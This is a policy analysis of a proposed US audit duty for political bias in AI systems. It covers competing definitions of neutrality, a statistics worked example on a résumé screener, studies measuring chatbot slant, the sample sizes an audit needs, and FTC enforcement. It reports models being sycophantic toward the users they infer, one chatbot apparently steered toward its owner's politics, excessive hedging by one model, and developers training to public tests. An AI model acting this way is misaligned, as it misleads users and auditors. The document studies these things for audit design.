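| Political figures and positions | A chatbot describes one party's senators more harshly than the other's | Chatbots |
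| Requests | A chatbot writes a speech for one side of a debate and declines to write one for the other | Chatbots |

An auditor can test for unequal treatment of users by asking the same question while posing as people with different politics, but must first decide what equal treatment would be. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposite policies that could each be called neutral. Under "uniform neutrality", everyone gets the same answer. For example, a question about where to register to vote gets a useful reply in liberal and conservative states alike. Under "reflective neutrality", the system mirrors the politics of whoever is using it. Such a chatbot would serve left and right equally well but give them contradictory answers. Developers have some reason to build one, since people tend to prefer models that reinforce their own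 views.

Viewpoint discrimination could mean unequal decisions about people, the reading closest to ordinary discrimination law. The person who loses a job or a loan is identifiable and often has not used the system, because the user is the employer or the bank. This reading also fits the fields section 801 lists as examples of high risk.

Blackburn's complaint about "bias against conservative figures" fits only if viewpoint discrimination includes how a system describes people. A senator whom a chatbot describes unfairly is not its user, and the chatbot is not deciding whether to hire her. The D.C. Act forbids denying people things such as services and facilities, which an unflattering description does not do. An auditor could still call it discrimination based on affiliation if the chatbot was consistently harsher about one party's politicians, but that would stretch the term beyond its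 usual legal sense. Section 801 therefore fits hiring and lending programs better than the chatbot answers Blackburn has complained about.

Refusals are the easiest of the four to count. Fisher and colleagues point out that refusing a political request can look neutral in a single case, while refusing only one side's requests biases the system as a whole. The auditor would have to match the two sides' requests carefully, because if one side's sample contained more threats or slurs, a higher refusal rate for that side would be very weak evidence of political bias. Equal refusal rates can also hide a difference in quality, such as a stirring speech for one candidate and a dull one for the other.

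### One résumé screener, conflicting findings

Even where the reading is clear, the auditor's choice of threshold can decide the result. For example, an auditor might submit 1,000 résumés to a screener built on a language model. The résumés are identical except that half list the campus Republican club and half list the campus Democratic club. A language model's outputs are usually somewhat random, so the screener might advance a résumé on one run and reject it on the next. It advances 150 of the 500 résumés from one side and 180 of the 500 from the other.

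The selection rates are 30 percent and 36 percent, so the impact ratio is 0.83. That is above 0.8, the rule of thumb employment lawyers call the four-fifths rule, so an auditor using it would report no problem.

Another auditor might ask whether chance could explain the gap. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance. The selection rate across both groups is 33 percent, so the standard error is the square root of 0.33 × 0.67 × (1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.030. Dividing the gap of 0.06 by the standard error gives a z of about 2.02, and statisticians conventionally call a result significant if z exceeds 1.96. If the club made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 4 percent of such tests. But some statisticians apply a continuity correction, a small adjustment made because résumés come in whole numbers, which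 lowers z to 1.95, just short of significance.

| Definition of discrimination | Result | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference in selection rates | 30% and 36% | Discrimination |
| Impact ratio below 0.8 | 0.83 | No discrimination |
| Statistically significant gap | z = 2.02 | Discrimination |
| Statistically significant gap, with correction | z = 1.95 | No discrimination |

Statistical significance also depends on the number of résumés tested. With the same selection rates, z would be only 0.64 with 50 résumés on each side and 6.4 with 5,000, while the impact ratio would be 0.83 in both cases. A provider who wanted a clean report would therefore prefer a significance test with a small sample. A very large sample can make a trivial gap significant. With 50,000 résumés on each side, selection rates of 35 and 36 percent would give a z of about 3.3.

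The four-fifths rule is the least convincing choice here. Agencies developed it for real groups of applicants, who differ in experience and qualifications as well as in race or sex, so some tolerance makes sense. These résumés differ only in the club listed. If the gap is real, the screener is responding to politics, and a ratio of 0.83 doesn't make that acceptable. The word "any" in section 801 also suggests a strict standard, although an auditor would still need to rule out chance.

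The result also depends on the legal definition used. Membership of a party's campus club probably counts as belonging to or endorsing a party, so it would meet the D.C. definition of affiliation. If the auditor replaced the clubs with one for gun rights and one for gun control, the same numbers would show no discrimination by affiliation, though they might show viewpoint discrimination. An auditor who looked only for unequal treatment of users would find none, because the users are employers, and the screener treats Republican and Democratic employers alike.

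### When equal answers are inaccurate

The two clubs in the résumé test should get the same result, but when a chatbot answers questions about the world, the facts sometimes favour one side.

Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot with paired prompts, which are identical except for the political side they name. One asks for an essay arguing that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, and the other asks for an essay arguing that it is not. The scientific evidence strongly supports the first claim, which American progressives accept more often than conservatives do. If the chatbot argues both sides with equal confidence, the second essay will mislead its reader. If it adds a note about the evidence to the second essay only, an auditor who counts such caveats will record a slant to the left.

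Accuracy can also look like right-wing bias. Nuclear power causes far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, and Republicans tend to support it more than Democrats do. A chatbot that corrected a leaflet that exaggerated the dangers of nuclear power would seem to favour Republicans.

Descriptions of politicians pose the same problem. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a uniformly neutral system would express similar sentiment about Donald Trump and Barack Obama. But an accurate short biography of Richard Nixon has to mention Watergate, while Jimmy Carter had no comparable scandal. Bill Clinton's biography has to include his impeachment, and the elder George Bush was never impeached. An auditor could reduce the effect of individual records by comparing hundreds of politicians, but this works fully only if the two parties' politicians have similar records on average, which the auditor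 cannot assume.

The obvious solution is to require equal treatment on questions of value, such as whether abortion should be legal, and accuracy on questions of fact. This works well for many questions, but people disagree about whether some are questions of value or fact. Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree for choosing how a model should respond, and admit that it has trouble with whether human activity causes climate change. Section 801 gives the auditor no guidance on telling the two kinds of question apart. The purchasing rule for federal agencies at least lists truthfulness as a standard alongside "ideological neutrality".

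Under the First Amendment, a restriction can be viewpoint discrimination whether or not the disfavoured opinion is correct, so adopting that meaning would make the conflict worse. In *Chiles*, Colorado cited evidence linking conversion therapy to depression and suicide attempts, but the Supreme Court still classified the law as viewpoint discrimination. That approach reflects distrust of officials who decide which opinions people may express. It suits a government regulating its citizens much better than a chatbot answering a medical question, because the user wants the answer to take account of evidence.

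### Can a model be politically neutral at all?

Fisher and colleagues argue, partly on philosophical grounds, that full neutrality, meaning not favouring some political viewpoints over others, is impossible. A commitment to neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. The middle of the political spectrum is also a position, so a model cannot become neutral by moving there. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. No one could confirm that a model was neutral either, because the consequences of its answers are uncertain and its makers' true intentions are hidden.

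They also argue that a model inherits political leanings from its training data and raters, and that even a model that was neutral on average could sometimes give a biased answer because its outputs are partly random.

Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. For a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or answer and disclose its bias. A developer can also give every user the same answers, match each user's politics, or publish the system's known leanings. The eighth approach relies on a market in which many systems with different biases compete.

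Each approximation has drawbacks. Refusing to answer frustrates people and can keep them from getting information they need, such as their legal rights. Presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one. Disclosing a bias does not remove its influence on readers.

The researchers tested their scheme on several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long since replaced. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3 percent of its answers to questions of political opinion, which was the response the researchers wanted. Claude also did so for 68.8 percent of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers considered it excessive caution. GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, and a small human check found only 75 percent agreement, so the exact figures deserve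 little weight. It matters more that the researchers had to choose the desired response to each type of question, and they called those choices subjective.

One reply to the impossibility argument is that it sets the standard too high. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible, in which political principles do not assume that one idea of the good life is better than others. This still depends on values such as tolerance, but most Republicans and Democrats share them. First Amendment law similarly requires governments to be neutral in their reasons for restricting speech, but does not require every restriction to affect all speakers equally. A developer could meet a comparable standard by writing guidelines that never favour a side and applying them consistently.

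Some of the philosophical points are also less persuasive for chatbots than for governments. A country that stays out of a war may well help the stronger army, but a chatbot that declines to give its opinion on abortion has a much smaller effect because its users can easily find opinions elsewhere. The chatbot can also describe the moderate position without adopting it. An auditor who can read the developer's guidelines and system prompt would have good evidence, though not proof, of any hidden intentions.

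These replies are reasonable grounds for auditing political bias, but they don't justify the wording of section 801. An auditor can check whether a chatbot refuses one side more often, or whether a screener responds to a party's name. Detecting "any" discrimination is a different task if some bias is unavoidable. The approximations also can't all be the standard, because they conflict. For example, a chatbot can't give everyone the same answers and also match each user's politics.

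Relying on a variety of competing systems would conflict with the audit most directly. Fisher and colleagues suggest that biased systems could balance one another, as newspapers with different politics do, but they cite earlier studies finding that most models at the time leaned liberal. On that view, a chatbot built openly for conservatives would make the market as a whole more neutral. Section 801 would require each high-risk system to be tested separately, so if the FTC classed that chatbot as high-risk, its auditor would have to report it as biased.

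## How political bias in AI models is measured, and what has been found

Section 801 lets the auditor choose the test. Researchers, journalists and AI companies have tried several methods, nearly all on chatbots or the models behind them. By default, most models give left-leaning answers to American political questions. The measured lean depends heavily on the method, and some tests show no lean or a lean to the right.

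### Political questionnaires

The earliest tests gave models online political quizzes designed for people. The model agrees or disagrees with a series of statements, and the quiz's scoring places it on a map of left and right. Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) applied such quizzes to 24 conversational models, and most came out left of centre, though one quiz, the Nolan Test, classified most of them as centrist.

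Researchers using these quizzes usually force the model to pick one of the listed answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that models' answers to a popular quiz, the Political Compass Test, changed when they altered the wording or the way they forced a choice, and changed again when the models could reply freely. They also pointed out that real users rarely ask chatbots survey questions.

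*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) confirmed the problem on a larger scale, running eight open models through 300 versions of the Political Compass Test, in 14 languages. Most models still leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions shifted considerably with the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format.

The asker's stated identity can matter even more. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 500 strongly partisan survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By default, the models' answers were closer to those of Democratic voters on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When they added one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat,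 it rose only to between 85 and 93 percent.

Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models partly give the assumed asker the answer that person wants, which is called sycophancy. When asked to describe the default asker, the models usually described a researcher, pollster or academic. They also predicted that this person wanted the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time. The two researchers acknowledge that such predictions are weak evidence of how a model produces its answers, and they regard the default lean as real. But a conservative who mentions his politics may see little of that lean, and an auditor looking for unequal treatment of users could count the change in answers as a fault.

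### Votes, candidates and essays

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared how AI models respond to general political statements with how they vote on particular Swiss laws. He gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss candidates also answer, and the models agreed most with the parties of the left. He then had leading models vote on 48 real referendums, using the government's information booklets. In these votes, most of the eight models he analysed agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes.

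Grok, the model Elon Musk has promoted as an alternative to "woke" AI, answered no on 45 of the 48 Swiss referendums. It rejected progressive and conservative proposals about equally often, which looks more like caution about change than ideology. One weakness of the test is that its main analysis used only a short summary of each proposal and required a yes or no answer. Another is that the referendums took place between 2021 and 2026, so some models' training data may have included the results. GPT-5.4's answers matched the Swiss vote in 47 of the 48 referendums.

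Results were similar for Sweden's election. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts, including opinion pieces and social media posts, that six models wrote on 107 political issues. Five models usually stayed near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. A centrist position in Sweden or Switzerland may be left of centre in the United States, so neither result directly contradicts the American findings.

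An average can also hide strong positions on individual topics. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models to vote on bills before Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer a national voter survey. Many looked moderate overall only because strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative ones on others. An auditor who reported only the average would miss these positions, although section 801 requires the audit to detect "any" discrimination.

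Before the November 2026 midterm elections, a research studio called Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them not to hedge. TechCrunch reported the results, and Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers, and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92 percent. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

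OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, which does not show what people see in ChatGPT. A forced choice also reveals little about ordinary conversations, where a chatbot can describe both candidates. Still, gaps this large are hard to dismiss. They run in opposite directions, supporting the complaint about bias against conservatives for one company's model and contradicting it for another's.

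### Ratings by ordinary Americans

According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the political slant of 24 models by comparing their anonymous answers on 30 political topics. They collected 180,126 judgments.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived left-leaning slant, four times that of Google's, followed by those of xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. Respondents saw models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek as close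 to neutral on average.

The researchers also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. Respondents then perceived less slant, especially if they were Republicans, and rated the answers as better. This is useful for developers, since adding one sentence to a system prompt takes almost no effort.

The agreement between Democrats and Republicans is the strongest part of this evidence, because Democrats have little reason to imagine a bias in their own favour. But Hall accepts that a correct answer can seem slanted and that a neutral-sounding one can be wrong. Large surveys are also too expensive to repeat regularly, so an auditor would struggle to run one for every new model.

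In June 2026 the Washington Post put the same questions to newer models (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). It limited each answer to 30 words, and a reporter marked whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder reported the figures in *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. GPT-5.5 presented only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still presented only left-leaning arguments in 40 percent of its answers. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as built on "conservative principles", did so in half its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers.

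Anthropic replied that most people do not use Claude this way and that it normally has more room for context. OpenAI could not reproduce the results. Thirty words leave little room for a second view, though Gemini usually included one. The test had only about 30 questions, so the difference between Claude and Grok amounts to one answer. The Decoder adds that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, and that giving both sides would therefore not always improve an answer. That argument doesn't apply to GPT-5.5's support for single-payer health care or higher taxes on the wealthy, which are largely questions of value.

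### OpenAI's test of its own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test the company built for ChatGPT. It contains about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. Of the five, one is neutral, one leans mildly left, one leans mildly right, and two are emotionally charged, one from each side. A charged liberal question on immigration refers to "racist border militarization", and the conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

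A version of GPT-5 then graded each answer from 0 for objective to 1 for very biased. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying that view
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI found little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Its older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. The most common faults were expressing personal opinions, covering issues one-sidedly and amplifying the user's language.

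In OpenAI's test, charged liberal questions pulled the models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did. Törnberg and Schimmel found that a conservative asker moves models further, but they measured the distance from a model's default answers, which already lean left. OpenAI measured the distance from what it considers an objective answer. A model that leaned left and tended to agree with its user could produce both results.

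OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That is a percentage of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If 1 percent of responses concerned politics, for instance, up to 1 percent of the political ones could be biased.

OpenAI wrote the definition of objectivity, the questions, and the reference answers it used to check the grader. The grader was also one of the models being tested. The test excluded answers based on web searches, where the choice of sources could introduce a slant. An independent auditor could not simply adopt the results for these reasons, though they do not make the results wrong.

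### Anthropic's paired prompts

A month later, Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which directly compares a model's treatment of two sides using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. In one pair, one prompt is about Democratic health care policy and the other is about Republican health care policy. The tasks include writing persuasive essays, stories and jokes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The main measure, even-handedness, was whether both requests got helpful answers with similar depth and similarly strong evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also recorded refusals and whether answers acknowledged opposing views.

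Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Refusals were rare, at 3 percent for Sonnet, 5 percent for Opus and 9 percent for Llama 4, the highest rate. These results do not support a general claim that chatbots refuse conservatives or serve them badly. But the scores don't record the direction of any bias, so they can't show which side Llama 4 treated worse.

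Gemini scored highest, even though the Claude models ran with a system prompt instructing them to be even-handed, while Gemini and GPT-5 ran without any system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences can affect the scores.

Claude's grades of its own responses could be biased, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two models agreed on 92 percent of individual pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. This agreement doesn't show that the grades are accurate, because models trained on much the same text could make the same mistakes.

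Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the two graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one politely avoided the request, for example by saying that the issue was complex. Claude marked such pairs down. Both graders had the same instructions, so Llama 4's score depended partly on how the grader interpreted them.

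### What outside researchers found with the same method

Anthropic released its prompts, and researchers led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, ran them on newer models. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports even-handedness of about 90 percent for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 53 percent for Grok 4.3. The earlier Grok 4 scored 96 percent in Anthropic's run. Some of the drop may come from different settings, since Anthropic had used Grok's system prompt.

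Phan and colleagues also built a stricter test from 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. It scores models on helpfulness and on sentiment consistency, which is whether they use the same tone, caveats and standards of proof for both sides. In one example, GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity at length under ten headings, but declined to make "a blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique with more qualifications.

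No leading model reached 50 percent on sentiment consistency, partly because the scoring deducts points for even slight differences. The pairs are also imperfect. One pair is Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and an accurate account of their presidencies would not be symmetrical.

For four models, the scores can be set beside the Washington Post's results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | Even-handedness | Sentiment consistency |
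|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 53% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 91% | 40.5% |

GPT-5.5 looks heavily slanted in the first column and nearly the best in the second. Both results can be right, because a model can write equally good essays for either side on request and still recommend the left's policy when asked what the country should do. Section 801 does not specify which test to use, so a provider could hire an auditor who uses the more flattering one.

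### Hiring tools and other decisions

No one appears to have published a test of a hiring program for bias by party affiliation. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reviews experiments on how language models treat résumés and other texts about people. Researchers have varied dialect, pronouns, disability-related awards, and names that suggest race or sex. The results conflict even for names. Some models favoured white applicants, and others gave higher scores to women.

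*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared pairs of résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. An auditor could easily test for political bias in the same way, by changing only which party's student club the applicant lists. The paper also found that racial bias reversed direction between generations of models, so the results of last year's audit may not hold for this year's models.

Auditing real decisions would be harder. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes the first large study of hiring algorithms in actual use. A similar study of political bias would require data on applicants' politics, which employers seldom record and many applicants would rather not disclose.

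The closest evidence on party labels comes from Austria. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) tested whether models judged the same political statements as more positive or negative when different party names were attached. Models judged a statement more positively when it carried the name of the Greens or the Social Democrats than when it carried no party name. Earlier research had found that human coders reacted only to parties at the ideological extremes, but the models also reacted to the main centre-left and centre-right parties. The experiment shows that a party's name alone can change a model's judgment, though labelling a sentence is very different from rejecting a job applicant, and the models are now old.

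Phan and colleagues cite a similar result by Huff and Lucas, who gave models descriptions of hypothetical violent incidents. The models called an incident terrorism more readily if the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than if he was Christian or left-wing. The result for right-wing perpetrators fits the usual conservative complaint about "woke" AI, but the result for Muslim perpetrators does not.

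### Where slant comes from

Training data is probably one cause of political bias in models. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the opinions in the training data of several open models with the opinions the models expressed. Across eight policy issues, the correlation was 0.88 (a perfect correlation would be 1). Eight issues is a small sample, and correlation does not prove that the data caused the opinions, but a model trained to continue text would be expected to reproduce the opinions in that text.

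The later stage of training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, may add to the lean. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado found that models that had not gone through this stage scored close to the political centre, while finished chatbots scored left of centre. However, these earlier-stage models often answered incoherently, and random answers tend to average out near the middle of a quiz, so their scores may be weak evidence of centrism.

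*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Fulay and colleagues, who found that training for truthfulness increased left-leaning tendencies in larger models. The left's positions may have matched the evidence more often on the questions the researchers used, or the examples of truthful answers may themselves have been slanted. A developer asked to make a model both truthful and neutral would need to know which explanation is right.

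The clearest hint of deliberate political steering comes from Grok. In the Washington Post's test, it took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights that matches Musk's public views, and The Decoder infers that someone adjusted the model. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. This evidence is circumstantial, since neither tester had access to Grok's training.

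Developers can reduce measured slant whatever its cause. Phan and colleagues retrained a small open model on roughly 1,000 prompts, rewarding it for balanced and helpful answers. Its even-handedness on Anthropic's test rose from 82 to 98 percent, and its sentiment consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent.

### Does slant change users' views?

Two experiments found that talking with language models can shift people's political views. In Potter and colleagues' *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), an experiment with 935 voters, those who talked with language models moved towards Joe Biden compared with a control group. About 20 percent of the Trump supporters became less supportive of him. University of Washington researchers gave Democrats and Republicans versions of ChatGPT with a deliberate liberal or conservative bias. Members of both parties tended to move towards the bias of the version they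 used.

A later experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues tested ordinary slant and deliberate persuasion separately. Models told to argue one side of an issue shifted voters' attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with ordinary conversations. When the same models talked naturally, the researchers detected no persuasive effect, and the data ruled out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count as meaningful. The older experiment concerned a choice between two candidates and used much older models, which may explain the difference. For now, there is much better evidence that models can persuade people when instructed to than that their default lean does.

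Telling people that a model is biased can also make it less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model tried to correct people's misconceptions. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who received no warning, but by only 0.86 among those given a strong warning that the model was politically biased. Publicizing an audit's finding of bias might therefore lead some users to discount accurate corrections as well as slanted ones.

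### How many prompts an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot refuses conservative requests about immigration more often than liberal ones, and the true refusal rates are 15 percent and 10 percent, respectively. The auditor uses the conventional 5 percent significance level and wants 80 percent power, which means the test would detect a gap of this size four times out of five.

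The usual approximation for the number of prompts on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)²

The test needs about 680 prompts per side, calculated as 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025. The first number is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The second measures how much refusals vary by chance, and the third is the square of the gap between the two sides' refusal rates, which is 5 percentage points.

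That number applies to one topic. Anthropic's test has nine pairs per topic, and OpenAI's has five questions. With nine prompts per side, a standard exact test would find a significant difference only if the chatbot refused at least five more requests from one side than from the other, for example five against none. Both companies designed their tests to measure overall performance, for which they have far more data. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs combined could detect a difference between refusal rates of 10 percent and about 13.5 percent, but they could not show whether a model is fair on abortion and biased on guns.

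Covering 150 topics at 680 prompts per side would take 204,000 prompts. Even if the chatbot treated both sides identically, an auditor testing each topic at the 5 percent significance level should expect to find seven or eight significant gaps by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent by the number of topics, which raises the requirement to about 1,700 prompts per side and the total to roughly half a million.

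A study also needs more data when refusals are rare. Distinguishing refusal rates of 3 and 5 percent, which are closer to what Anthropic measured for Claude, would take about 1,500 prompts per side. Matched pairs can reduce that number, because a request refused for one side is often refused for the other.

A well-funded auditor could generate this many answers, and the Swedish researchers analysed 148,000 texts. Writing enough different requests is harder, because 700 rewordings of one question about border walls are not 700 independent tests of how a chatbot handles immigration. People also could not read half a million answers at a reasonable cost, so a model would have to grade most of them.

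### Could an audit give reasonable assurance?

A model used as a grader can itself be politically biased. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested how models classify news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2.0 percent of far-right content. A grader with these faults could exaggerate a chatbot's left-wing slant and overlook a right-wing one. An auditor could have people from both parties check a sample of the grades, though human graders also disagree fairly often.

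If the test prompts are public, a developer can train its model to do well on them without necessarily improving its answers to other questions, but if they are secret, outsiders can't check whether the pairs were fair. Access to real conversations, which section 801 might give the auditor, would help the auditor choose realistic requests, but someone would still have to decide which conservative request corresponds to which liberal one.

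Updates can also make an audit out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists leading OpenAI models released in March, April, July and September 2026. An audit completed in February would have covered none of them. A company can rewrite a system prompt overnight without releasing a new model. Lott already runs a website that tests chatbots every day, although it uses the Political Compass Test and so has the same faults. An auditor could rerun a better test after each major update, but section 801 requires only one audit a year.

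An auditor can give reasonable assurance about a narrow claim. If a chatbot refused 10 percent of 680 suitable requests from each side, the auditor could report that the gap in refusal rates was probably no larger than about three percentage points for that kind of request and that version of the chatbot. No sample could show that the audit would detect "any" viewpoint discrimination, because halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of prompts required.

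An audit for political bias is most likely to be convincing when it tests a résumé screener. The screener outputs a score or a decision, so nobody has to grade the tone of an essay, and the auditor can change one line of a résumé and keep the rest the same. The result would still apply only to the version tested and the political signals the auditor chose.

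## How the duties would be enforced

Only the FTC could enforce the audit and training duties. Section 801(c) treats a violation of either duty as a violation of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company could face a fine for a first offence.

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in general terms. A company that breaks this ban for the first time usually faces only an order to stop, and pays a civil penalty only if it later breaks the order. If a company breaks a specific FTC rule, the agency can seek a penalty for the first violation. Section 801(c) would let the FTC enforce the audit duty in the same way without first writing a rule, which can take years.

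### From an investigation to a court

The FTC might first notice a violation when a provider didn't submit its report. It could then send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. This would let the agency obtain the auditor's own report, which section 801 doesn't require the provider to submit. If the provider refused to comply, the FTC would have to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

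The FTC cannot impose the penalty itself. If its commissioners vote to seek one, they must first offer the case to the Department of Justice, and the agency can generally sue in its own name only if the department doesn't act within 45 days. Unless the company settles, as many do, a federal court then decides whether it broke the law and how much it owes.

The government would also have to show that the company knew its conduct was unlawful, or should have known from the circumstances. A company that skipped its audit after the FTC had published a list of high-risk uses would struggle to claim it didn't know. If the agency instead decided case by case which uses were high-risk, a chatbot developer could plausibly say it had no way of knowing the duty applied to chatbots.

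The FTC couldn't enforce the duties against some providers. The FTC Act exempts banks and generally doesn't cover nonprofit organisations, and section 801(c) gives the agency only the "same jurisdiction" as that Act. A bank that counted as the provider of its own lending system would be subject to a yearly audit requirement that the FTC couldn't enforce. The agency probably also couldn't enforce the requirement for a nonprofit university's admissions program or a system built by a police department, even though section 801 lists education and law enforcement as examples of high risk.

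### The price of a missed audit

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (National Law Review, 2026) describes this as the most the FTC can seek in litigation. Agencies normally raise such amounts every year for inflation, but they did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented the collection of the necessary price data (Vought, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026).

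Section 801 doesn't specify what counts as one violation, but under the FTC Act each day of a continuing failure to comply is a separate violation. A provider that went a full year without a required audit could therefore owe up to about $19.4 million for each system (365 × $53,088). A report submitted 90 days late could cost up to $4.8 million. The FTC might argue that each untrained employee is a separate violation of the training duty. A company that trained none of its 10,000 employees would then face a theoretical maximum of $531 million.

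Courts can set the penalty far below the maximum. They must consider the company's culpability, its record, its ability to pay and the effect on its business. In *United States v. Reader's Digest Association* (1981), a federal appeals court let the government count nearly 18 million mailings as separate violations of an FTC order but upheld a penalty of $1.75 million, about ten cents per mailing.

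Other parts of the draft set harsher penalties. Under Title VI, a developer of advanced AI that refused to take part in the Department of Energy's safety evaluations would pay at least $1 million a day, almost nineteen times the maximum daily penalty the FTC could seek for one missed audit.

### What the FTC could do with a bad report

A provider would violate section 801 if it failed to commission an audit, withheld relevant material from the auditor, misled the auditor or did not report the results on time. A finding of political bias would not itself be a violation.

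A weak audit is harder to classify as a violation. The provider must ensure an audit with "a reasonable level of assurance", so the FTC could argue that asking a chatbot twenty questions isn't enough. But the text sets no standard, so a court would struggle to decide how many questions would be. Section 801 places all the duties on the provider, so a careless auditor would face no penalty under it.

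An audit report that found bias could still expose a company to action under the FTC's existing powers, which section 801(c) expressly preserves. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC would have a fairly strong case against a company that advertised its chatbot as politically neutral while holding an audit report that found it biased.

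A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This test suits hiring programs better, since applicants can lose income and usually cannot choose which program an employer uses. In 2023 the FTC brought an unfairness case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, alleging that its facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's argument. In a hiring case, the FTC would also have to persuade a court that job applicants count as consumers.

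#### The proposed policy on undisclosed ideology

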